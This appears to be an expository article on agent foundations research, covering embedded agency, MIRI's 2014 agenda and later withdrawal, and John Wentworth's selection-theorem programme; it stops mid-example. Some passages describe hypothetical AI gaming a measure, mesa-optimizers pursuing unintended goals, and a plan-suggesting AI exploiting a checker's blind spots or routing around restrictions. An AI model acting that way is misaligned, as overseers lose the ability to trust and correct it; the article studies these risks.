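# Restatements since 2021 of the case for agent foundations research

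## What agent foundations is and how its founders argued for it

Agent foundations is research toward a general, mostly mathematical account of agents, meaning systems that model the world and act to bring about goals. It grew out of worry about advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the programme, published its first research agenda in December 2014, and some years later turned from the research to policy work. Since 2021 a number of theorists, most of them outside MIRI, have written new arguments for continuing the research.

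All of these arguments concern AI alignment, which *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) defines as the technical problem of designing, training and testing highly capable systems so that they produce the outcomes their creators want, and no others. Much work on alignment is "prosaic", meaning that researchers take AI systems built with present methods and try, mostly by experiment, to make them behave as intended. Agent foundations researchers doubt that anyone can yet say precisely what an agent is, or what it would mean for one agent to serve another's goals faithfully. They want to answer these questions before AI systems become too capable to correct.

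### The standard model and where it breaks

Economics, statistics and AI share a textbook model of an agent. The agent's beliefs are probabilities. Its goals are a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes o of

P(o | a) × U(o).

Someone might think rain is 30 percent likely and value a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8 and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it is worth 8, so under the model they should take it. The agent learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and shifts weight towards those that predicted what it then observed.

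This works for a player who sits outside the game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems that the two MIRI researchers first released in 2018, calls such a player Alexei and has him play a video game. The game is a function from his button presses to the pixels on the screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, is an agent of this kind.

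Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change, and she has no clearly defined input and output channels separating her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate copy of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else. This situation is called embedded agency, and every human and every real computer is in it. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four problems but warn that these overlap.

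### Choosing between actions one can predict

They use "decision theory" to mean the problem of how an embedded agent should compare its possible actions. The formula above requires P(o | a) for every action, including those the agent will reject. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which action it will take, in which case the others have probability zero. Since P(o | a) equals P(o and a) divided by P(a), its value for a rejected action is then 0/0.

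The five-and-ten problem reveals a more serious difficulty. An agent that cares only about money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own source code. Before acting, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one where x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Now consider the statement P: "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0." Suppose the agent found a proof of P. It would take the 5 and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would be true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent did not take the 10. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can establish that much by inspecting its own code. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says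 that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P" can prove P outright:

□(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".

So a proof of P exists. Given enough time the agent finds it, and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no satisfactory formal meaning for an agent that can see itself, even when the whole decision is to pick the larger sum. They do not expect real machines to pass up the $10 this way. The obvious fix is to make the agent sometimes act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. This helps in many cases but misleads the agent in others. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard might get away with one random theft and learn that stealing pays. But if he stole habitually, an interviewer who could read his character would never hire him.

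### Fitting the world into a smaller head

The second of the four problems, embedded world-models, concerns learning. A forecaster can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On this score, Bayes' rule guarantees that a Bayesian learner who began with weight π(h) on a hypothesis h will never trail h by more than log(1/π(h)), however long the record runs. A hypothesis that started with a weight of one in a thousand can therefore beat the learner by at most about 10 bits in total.

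The guarantee compares the learner with hypotheses on its own list. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong, as must be the case for an agent too small to hold the true one, the learner can still fail in many other ways. For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 40 percent of the time or that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. If the coin is fair, the learner will swing back and forth between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other for as long as the tossing lasts. The known theorems about AIXI's actions, as distinct from its predictions, all assume that the true hypothesis is on the list.

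A small agent could still hold the right theory of the world in compressed form, as a physicist can write down equations that she cannot solve. It would then face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from its own beliefs. In MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the example of a ball that drops into a box through one chute, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine, and leaves by one of two other chutes. A reasoner with the complete blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing the mechanism takes more work than the reasoner can do.

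Standard probability theory cannot describe that reasoner, because it assumes that anyone who accepts a set of premises knows all their consequences, and it gives every logical truth probability 1. Simply relaxing the rule does not work either. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The best-known partial answer is logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Roughly, it requires only that no quickly computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's probabilities.

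### Trusting something smarter

An agent that can improve itself or build a helper has to make sure that the more capable agent it produces still works toward the original goals. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation, and they suggest looking at it from the helper's side, as if trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may be too inconsistent to count as wanting anything in particular, and its picture of the world may make no sense. The helper can also make it appear to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

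An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check each of the successor's moves in advance, since if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It must trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that formal systems that reason this way about themselves become inconsistent, which is another consequence of the mathematics behind the five-and-ten problem.

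Even a trustworthy successor needs a goal, and stating one is difficult because of Goodhart's law. A measure that stands in for a goal stops tracking the goal once the measure is optimized. How far the two diverge depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard a process searches for options that score well. Taking the best of ten billion candidates applies far more pressure than taking the best of ten. Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms. In the mildest, "regressional" form, the measure is noisy. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find that their skill stands out less than their height does. In the "causal" form, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, just as people carry umbrellas when it rains but carrying one doesn't bring rain. The "extremal" form appears when the search reaches options quite unlike the ordinary ones in which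 the correlation held. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, needed leg braces to walk. The "adversarial" form arises when the options include an agent with reasons to game the measure.

They add that these forms tend to appear in roughly that order as pressure rises. If so, good behavior in mild tests is weak evidence of how a measure will behave under a powerful optimizer. Much of the later case for agent foundations depends on this claim, which the survey offers as a rule of thumb, without proof or data.

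One proposed remedy, the "quantilizer", quantifies the optimization pressure. It takes a distribution of actions that people already trust, discards all but the top fraction f by score, and draws at random from what remains. If the score overrates actions from the trusted distribution by c on average, it overrates the chosen action by at most c/f in expectation. With an average error of 0.1, this bound is 1 when choosing from the top 10 percent and 10 when choosing from the top 1 percent. Finding a trusted distribution is a separate problem.

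### Parts with goals of their own

The remaining problem, subsystem alignment, arises inside a single agent. An agent that builds houses might create a sub-agent to build the stairs. If that sub-agent cares only about stairs, it has no reason to leave room for bedrooms. The designer wants it to care about stairs in the context of a house, without having to put a second complete house-builder inside the first.

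Subsystems can also arise by accident. Machine learning searches a huge space of programs for one that scores well, and a good enough search might find a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Such a program is called a "mesa-optimizer", and its goal can be anything that correlated with a high score during training. The survey cites evolution as a precedent, since it selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

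Testing may fail to catch a bad program. Suppose an acceptable program prints 1 forever, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length will print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait grows with program length faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible run of good behaviour can certify a program as safe. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help, because the worst one dominates the average. The mathematics is sound, but it covers all possible programs. It does not establish which programs a particular training method tends to find, which a prosaic researcher would want to know.

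### What the founders said theory would deliver

These puzzles don't by themselves show that the people building AI need the answers. Demski and Garrabrant note that evolution made human brains without understanding any of this. MIRI's researchers had to argue separately that theory mattered for safety, and they did so in different ways over the years.

The 2014 agenda makes the most conventional engineering case. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they hold that tests cannot establish that a system is aligned. As a warning, they cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that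 seemed relevant would never have revealed that option, and a system with superhuman abilities would presumably find even stranger ones.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore argue that confidence in a system has to rest on a formal understanding, which includes both a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why it solves that problem. The explanation has to wait until someone has a design, but work on stating the problem can start earlier, and they propose to do that work. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal solution can see what a practical method should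 approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want the same for general intelligence. They promise conceptual tools for designing and judging practical methods, and acknowledge that the theory may be too idealized to run.

Chess also gives a reason to doubt the argument. People trust a modern chess program largely because it wins, and few of them could justify its judgement of a position from first principles. Soares and Fallenstein can answer that losing a game does no harm, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might allow no second attempt. That answer is fair, but it makes the case depend less on the value of theory and more on the claim that trial and error will fail. They support that claim with a judgement that systems built from poorly understood methods might well reach superintelligence, and would then probably be impossible to align.

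They chose problems that met four criteria: progress was possible now, few others were studying them, solving them would help with aligned systems in particular, and handing them over to an AI would be unsafe. They admit that the third criterion is debatable, since a theory of good reasoning could help anyone build a more capable machine. According to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute added "agent foundations" to the agenda's title only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting.

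In 2018 MIRI put its case differently by publishing Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* on its site. The dialogue is set in a world that wants to reach the Moon but has neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. Alfonso, a sceptic, supposes that her institute fears malevolent spaceplanes. Beth replies that the real difficulty is theoretical and that most people in rocketry overlook it. A rocket pointed at the Moon's current position in the sky, she explains, may well not reach the Moon. In the story, theory makes it possible to think about the route at all, and a rocket design would come much later.

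The rocket analogy explains well why someone might work on problems that no engineer has asked about. It is weak evidence, though, because every reader already knows that Newtonian mechanics exists, is compact and governs rockets. Critics of agent foundations dispute that minds have a theory of that kind, and the analogy cannot help settle that dispute.

MIRI calls the general aim deconfusion. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), published under Nate Soares's name, describes this as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares recalls puzzling at the age of ten over how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, yet by twenty he could reason about infinity soundly because later mathematicians had worked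 out the concepts and could pass them on. Similarly, he says, Michael Faraday had the right intuitions about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages of notes to convey them, and James Clerk Maxwell later put them into a few equations.

In AI, the argument goes, people can build very capable systems by trial and error, without clear concepts, much as evolution did. Pointing such a system at a chosen task takes far more precision, yet Soares finds that he comes close to talking nonsense when he tries to say what "optimization" or "aiming" means. Theory would supply concepts exact enough to state the alignment problem, so that future developers could work on it with a clear understanding of it. On this account, MIRI valued logical induction, whether or not anyone would ever run the algorithm, because researchers could now write down at least one way to assign sensible probabilities to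 unproved mathematical statements, which they could not do a few years earlier.

Outsiders find it hard to judge progress toward a goal of this sort. MIRI acknowledged this at the time, saying that the case for its results rested mostly on abstract argument and only weakly on demonstrations.

Demski and Garrabrant are even more modest. They describe agent foundations as closer to science than to engineering and driven by curiosity about a central mystery, and they decline to tie each puzzle to a specific way an AI might fail. They do think developers will be in a bad position if they build powerful optimizers while confused about basic concepts. They leave aside the question of why insights from agent foundations in particular should be necessary, which they say is a long debate.

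Rice and Manheim collected the arguments in circulation and found that proponents often used several at once or left unclear which one they meant. The weakest argument is that the research is of some use to safety. A stronger one is that it provides deconfusion, without which nobody can align advanced AI. Two more ambitious arguments are that it will produce a precise theory with which we can understand and predict how AI systems will act. The theory would cover at least one advanced system in the "precise specification" argument, and people could then build that system from the ground up. In the "prediction" argument, it would cover every system, including opaque ones produced by machine learning.

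The difference matters for judging the field. Someone who expects the first dangerous systems to come from ordinary machine learning can accept that a theory for one specially designed agent is possible but see little use in it, because nobody will be building that agent. A theory that covered every system would answer this objection, but it is much harder to develop.

### Who counts as independent

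Theorists who took up the case after 2021 are loosely called "independent" here if they argued for agent foundations from their own research programmes and not as MIRI staff. MIRI may still have influenced them, and the term does not specify who funded their work. John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Altair count as independent, though Kosoy is the least clear case because MIRI's May 2018 newsletter lists her as an associate of the institute. Nate Soares does not qualify. He co-wrote the 2014 agenda, put his name to the 2018 account of deconfusion, and headed MIRI when he argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities would generalize further than its alignment. His argument is a restatement from within the founders' own circle, so its agreement with MIRI's earlier views is not extra evidence for them.

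## MIRI's withdrawal from the research, 2020 to 2024

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations in stages. This had been its main work from 2013, but in 2017 it moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy line of research. It declared that newer line largely a failure in December 2020, and it kept an agent foundations team until June 2024. What MIRI published at the time doesn't support the conclusion that it had tried the theory and found that it didn't work.

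### The research that MIRI said had failed

Outsiders know little about the work MIRI began in 2017, because MIRI kept most of it secret. MIRI described it as relying much more on hands-on programming than earlier projects had. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the institute would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It worried that open publication could speed progress toward an unchecked superintelligence.

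MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), dated 21 December, contained the clearest public description of the project and announced its failure. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues had looked for practical new foundations for an AI that people could align. They wanted to avoid building on gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small corrections by which developers train neural networks. The project had "largely failed", he wrote, in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. Nine days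 later, MIRI wrote more mildly in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made less concrete progress than it expected.

MIRI continued its agent foundations research. In the same December update, it named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how one divides up a situation, whereas older models take the boundary as given. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Some readers still took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, and a MIRI employee explained online that the institute was scaling back only the newer directions.

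MIRI had defended the 2017 projects with the same appeal to deconfusion that it applied to older research such as logical induction, so their failure is some evidence against that way of working. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because outsiders never saw most of the projects' work and Soares himself could not name the cause of the failure.

### From research to policy

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous invitees in an online chat. MIRI published the transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). One participant asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate their work. He replied that he didn't know, and that the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him.

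Yudkowsky put this down to technical difficulty more than to politics. He expected that if a careful group were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the board, a less careful group would follow within three months to two years. The first group would have that long to align a system powerful enough to stop the second, and he thought this was too hard. The ideas he still wanted to try were in machine learning. He called them stupid and said they would need closed projects staffed by people he could trust. In its summary of the chat, MIRI reported that he saw almost no progress on alignment in the field and had no promising research ideas likely to change that.

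Another participant asked about slowing AI down by making the public afraid of it. Yudkowsky doubted that this would buy more than a short delay, and asked what purpose a delay would serve if everyone still died afterward. By 2023 MIRI had made delay its chief aim. In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, said MIRI had changed its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than it expected.

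Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was the institute's real advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation. According to another footnote, the agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI had made no effort to expand it. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still promised to support various technical research programmes.

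Two months later, on 14 June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or turning it into an independent group that MIRI would sponsor with separately raised money, before deciding to part ways. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He added that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

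Lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to close the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it was hiring for communications and governance. Some supporters of the research welcomed the split. One had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking with the team concluded that the team would do better in an organisation that was hopeful about its work.

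### Too slow, and perhaps too hard

MIRI might have dropped agent foundations because it judged the theory irrelevant to safety, too hard to complete, or too slow to arrive in time. A defender would need to answer the first objection by explaining how the theory would help, the second by finding a part of it that people can solve, and the third by finding more time or a faster way of working.

MIRI explained its withdrawal in the June newsletter. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they grew increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In December MIRI said that alignment research as a whole, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgement depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023,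 their median estimate put AGI nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier of 52.

The difficulty of alignment also contributed to the withdrawal. According to the January update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. If they are right, more time alone would not be enough for the research to succeed.

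None of these statements describes agent foundations as irrelevant. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying to readers of the June newsletter, said that the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though he thought the world was better off because it existed. One reader had asked why an institute campaigning for a pause would not fund the work the pause was supposed to allow time for. Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be useful only if a pause happened. This answer does not explain why the leaders had so little hope in this research in particular, and another reader asked for a proper post-mortem.

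### Four arguments and the AI each one assumes

Other critics did doubt that the theory would be of any use, but they did not all attack the same argument. Rice and Manheim's January 2022 inventory attaches names and objections to each of the four arguments: incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

Wei Dai's restatement of the case, based on incidental utility, is the weakest. He argued that decision theory helps people understand failures that come from flawed decision procedures in an AI. This assumes almost nothing about how developers will build the AI, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer agent foundations to anything else, and a small benefit is easily outweighed. Dai worried that such research could make AI more capable sooner, and gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

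According to the other three arguments, alignment is hopeless without the research. The deconfusion argument does not require the research to produce an exact theory, or any theory, as long as people come to understand minds and agency much better than they do now. It does not depend on how AI is built, but it does require that the clearer concepts be useful to whoever builds the system. Rice and Manheim report two replies. Richard Ngo pointed out that research on machine learning, or even cognitive psychology, might clear up the same confusions. Rohin Shah objected that an inexact theory cannot support enough further reasoning to be useful.

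Shah expected MIRI's theories always to be imprecise, which would leave them too far from any working AI to help align it. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on top of it, and imprecise if it supports one level at most, as a good analogy does. In their economics example, a theory of individual preferences would be precise if people could derive a theory of markets from it, and from that a theory of inflation and business cycles.

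Precise specification, the hope of building one well-understood agent from the ground up, requires the strongest assumption about how AI is built, which is that developers will be able to use the theory's methods in place of the mainstream ones. Rice and Manheim report Paul Christiano's objection that the details of good reasoning may be messy, in which case no such theory exists. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that such a theory might exist and still be useless. He gave AIXI as an example of closely related work that did not seem to have been applicable to real systems, and he suspected that axiomatic descriptions would be too demanding to apply in practice.

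The research that MIRI abandoned in 2020 is closest to the argument for precise specification, since Soares also hoped the first AGI would be built on foundations chosen for the purpose. The failure of that research is therefore stronger evidence against this argument than against the others.

Using a theory for prediction requires no assumption about how developers build AI, but the theory must cover every system. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for this use, although some critics wrote as if MIRI had. John Wentworth, who was outside MIRI, had argued for it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the underlying quantum laws, but without which physicists could predict little of interest in practice.

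As Rice and Manheim set out the case, the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification and prediction all depend on the premise that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. If prosaic alignment turned out to be enough, all three would fail, however good the theory was. MIRI's complaint about time most weakens the argument from precise specification, whereas deconfusion can be worth something even when half finished, provided that partial clarity helps.

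### What newcomers found

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher whom MIRI's Evan Hubinger had started mentoring in 2020, criticised the institute in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's transcript in 2021. He described much of MIRI's work as following one strategy of working out the best possible ways of thinking and deciding, then using the answer to predict and align an AGI. He was not much convinced. Even given the benefit of the doubt, he wrote, the strategy had achieved nothing big enough to justify MIRI's low opinion of everyone else's approach. He also thought that MIRI had never tried nearly as hard as most others in the field to explain why its work should matter.

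Shimi worried most about the effect on people entering the field. Some were drawn to MIRI's older work because it was the only formal part of alignment, and they lost touch with most of what mattered about the problem. Others concluded that they couldn't contribute without advanced mathematics. Shimi had mentored three such people and had to persuade them otherwise. Researchers in machine learning, meanwhile, were put off by what they saw as contempt for experiments. This saddened him all the more because he thought the best contributions of Yudkowsky and early MIRI were their less formal, philosophical ones.

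Shimi's evidence came from a handful of mentees and some testimonials, and he later added a note asking readers to treat his judgements as impressions written in frustration. Bensinger replied that MIRI had no contempt for experimental work, and that Yudkowsky meant all existing work was inadequate, including MIRI's. Shimi accepted that he had taken the criticism to mean that other people's research was worthless. Another participant thought his impression was understandable, since nearly everything MIRI had published centred on logic and decision theory. Shimi did not object to theory as such, and he listed Wentworth's work on abstraction as promising research.

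Wentworth, though a supporter, shared the complaint that MIRI had not explained itself. His *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022) imagines a newcomer who hears that alignment depends on odd, philosophical-sounding questions about agency and looks for the reason. The newcomer finds pieces of a worldview scattered across many posts, and one post that addresses the question "but does so entirely in metaphor". Wentworth did not name that post, but he very probably meant Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue, which LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, lists among its most relevant posts on agent foundations. Rice and Manheim had already catalogued the arguments, but had deliberately not tried to settle whether any of them was right. Wentworth found no straightforward explanation of why anyone had to answer these questions before alignment could make real progress,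 so he set out to write one.

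## The 2021 case from robustness to scale and shared confusions about agency

A few months before he wrote that explanation, Wentworth published a plan for his own research. In it, he shares a worry Garrabrant described in 2018, that an alignment proposal may work for the AI its designers have in mind but fail for one that is somewhat more or less capable.

### Three ways to depend on scale

Such a proposal lacks what Garrabrant calls robustness to scale. A robust proposal keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He distinguished three forms of robustness to scale in *Robustness to Scale* (2018).

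A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggested checking this by imagining that the AI had maximized whatever it optimizes for. Suppose designers give an AI an incentive to do one thing, then add restrictions so that the best way to do it has a side effect they want. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the designers lose the side effect.

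Robustness to scaling down means that a proposal doesn't rely on the AI being capable enough. Garrabrant imagined a system that predicts what people would approve of and takes only those actions. It would behave as intended if its predictions were perfect, but otherwise the errors may multiply as it combines many predicted people, until it is optimizing for a seemingly random goal. A weak system can't do a strong system's job, so he asked only that it fail gracefully. In *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), the alignment company Conjecture admitted that it had only recently seen the value of this kind of robustness, though robustness to scaling up had always seemed obviously important.

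Robustness to relative scale concerns differences in capability between the parts of a system. For example, one part might suggest plans while another checks them for flaws. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

Garrabrant wrote that he wanted to communicate the concept of robustness to scale, not to persuade anyone. He conceded that developers might have to depend on systems that aren't very robust and take care not to push them too far. He was concerned because he guessed that AI was still early on an S-shaped curve, so large jumps in capability might come quickly. One reader nonetheless called it a primary explanation of why MIRI-style research is useful and why alignment work should start early, presumably for the reason given in MIRI's 2014 agenda, that tests alone can't justify confidence in a more capable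 system.

### Wentworth's plan

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed that researchers first sort out their basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median guess put AGI only 10 to 15 years away.

He used "confusion" to mean the lack of a good frame. Researchers don't know which questions matter most, which approximations hold, what they can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but he saw strong reasons to think most current answers would not generalize. An approximation might fit one class of neural networks and fail on the next architecture. Engineers who put satellites into orbit, by contrast, know the main subproblems and can be fairly confident that their methods will carry over to the next mission.

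Wentworth also thought that people with quite different alignment projects were stuck on the same questions. Someone who inspects trained networks for hidden agents needs to know what would count as an agent, and where in the network it begins and ends. Someone who wants an AI to learn human values needs a way to locate the things people care about, which are trees and cars rather than quantum fields, in the AI's model of the world. Both need an account of how high-level things relate to the low-level parts that make them up, which Wentworth calls the problem of abstraction. He put it first because it blocked progress on so many other problems, and it became the centre of his later work.

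He wanted a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that could measure high-level concepts inside any system and report them in a standard form. Researchers could then test whether a model has a concept of trees or of human values. He expected the theory to yield better tools for inspecting neural networks even before it was complete.

The shared questions are real, but one theory may not answer them all. An engineer might devise a rough test for hidden agents that works on current networks without ever needing a general definition of an agent. Wentworth would object that the test could fail unnoticed on a new kind of network, which is the same worry about scale.

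He expected theory to be the bottleneck because trial and error needs a measure of success. A company can keep testing changes to its website and still not make a profit if it measures the wrong thing. Similarly, he wrote, no reasonable amount of work on extending the range of gliders will get anyone to the Moon. Researchers can invent proxy measures of alignment and improve their scores on them, but he didn't expect this to bring them meaningfully closer to an aligned AGI.

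This argument leaves room for building things. Wentworth noted that failed attempts to make amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he expected most of the work of understanding to go into getting theory to function in practice. He drew a comparison with the move from castles to skyscrapers, which required better materials and a science of structures, not just higher stacks of stone. Builders learned a great deal by loading single beams and columns under controlled conditions.

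### From designing agents to studying them

MIRI's slow progress was an obvious reason to doubt the timetable. Wentworth answered that MIRI had been asking not quite the right questions, in not quite the right ways. Its researchers had mostly started with properties they wanted an AGI to have, such as goals that stay stable when it modifies itself, and then looked for formalisms that would provide them. This explains their interest in agents that act on proofs, like the one in the five-and-ten problem, which someone trying to understand a bacterium's decisions would not use as a starting point.

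Wentworth took MIRI's work on "tiling" agents, which build copies of themselves, as a central example. MIRI treated these agents as proof systems that prove things about their successors. He saw the same problem as a baseline model of evolution. Researchers could add small random changes to the copies and compare the model with what living things do. He expected a general theory of agents to be easier to find than a theory of one ideal design, because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data. He also expected it to be more useful, since it would apply to whatever kind of AI people built. He was criticizing MIRI's typical past work, and he thought its team had been moving in his direction since *Embedded Agency*.

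Wentworth had come to the subject partly through biology. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the alignment podcast AXRP, he described how the bacterium E. coli finds sugar. A cell that small gets very noisy readings of the concentration around it, so it has to follow the trend over time. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. The number of attached groups stays high while the concentration is rising and returns to a baseline if it levels off. The cell keeps swimming while the trend is upward, but if the trend is downward it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

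Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations describe only chemical quantities, none of them labelled as a belief or a goal. Wentworth wanted a method for recovering any goals or world model from these low-level equations. Researchers could then apply it to the equally opaque numbers inside a neural network.

The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a very powerful AI might resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles E. coli. Wentworth agreed that the ideal matters, as the limit that real agents approach. But he thought people needed to look at real agents to get ideas about what the ideal looks like before they could write down its mathematics. If a real agent doesn't fit the mathematics, that strongly suggests the mathematics is wrong.

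Wentworth was looking for results he calls selection theorems. Evolution selects organisms that reproduce, machine learning selects networks that score well, and competition selects firms that make money. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as one that describes what sort of agent a process of this kind will favour across a broad class of environments. It might specify what mathematical object represents the agent's goals, what information passes between its parts, or how the abstract description corresponds to the physical system.

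One target was modularity. Organisms have fairly separate parts, and trained networks often seem to as well. A researcher could measure this in many networks and fit a curve to the results, but the curve might be useless for a network unlike those sampled. Wentworth wanted an explanation of why selection produces modules that would apply to such networks too. He suspected that search processes tend to find solutions that fill a large region of the space of possible designs and still work when the environment changes a little. In the AXRP interview, he admitted that researchers didn't yet have the right definition of modularity, let alone a theorem about it.

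Shah, who had doubted MIRI's theories, asked how any of this would solve alignment. Wentworth answered that researchers could use selection theorems to establish what kind of thing human values are, since evolution selected humans, and to learn what to look for when searching a trained network for unwanted agents. Shah found it plausible that the work would help and thought it more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed, though he remained more interested in studying particular routes to AGI.

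### A market with no utility function

Theorists already had some selection theorems, of which the coherence theorems were the best known. These show, roughly, that an agent either acts as if it were maximizing a utility function or wastes resources. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and eventually end up with the original fruit and less money. Since selection works against waste, one might expect it to produce agents with utility functions.

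In an ideal financial market nobody can extract free money, so the theorems suggest that the market as a whole maximizes something. Wentworth tried to work out what it was, then came across a result that economists call the non-existence of a representative agent, under which even an ideal market need not have a utility function. He explained in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that this is because the trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, which depends on their earlier trades.

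In the AXRP interview he outlined an example with Apple and Google shares but gave no worked figures. The following invented figures show the effect. Ann values each Apple share at 2 and each Google share at 1, while Ben values them at 1 and 2 respectively. Ann starts with 6 Apple shares and Ben with 6 Google shares, and they make up the whole market. Each accepts any swap that increases the value of what they hold.

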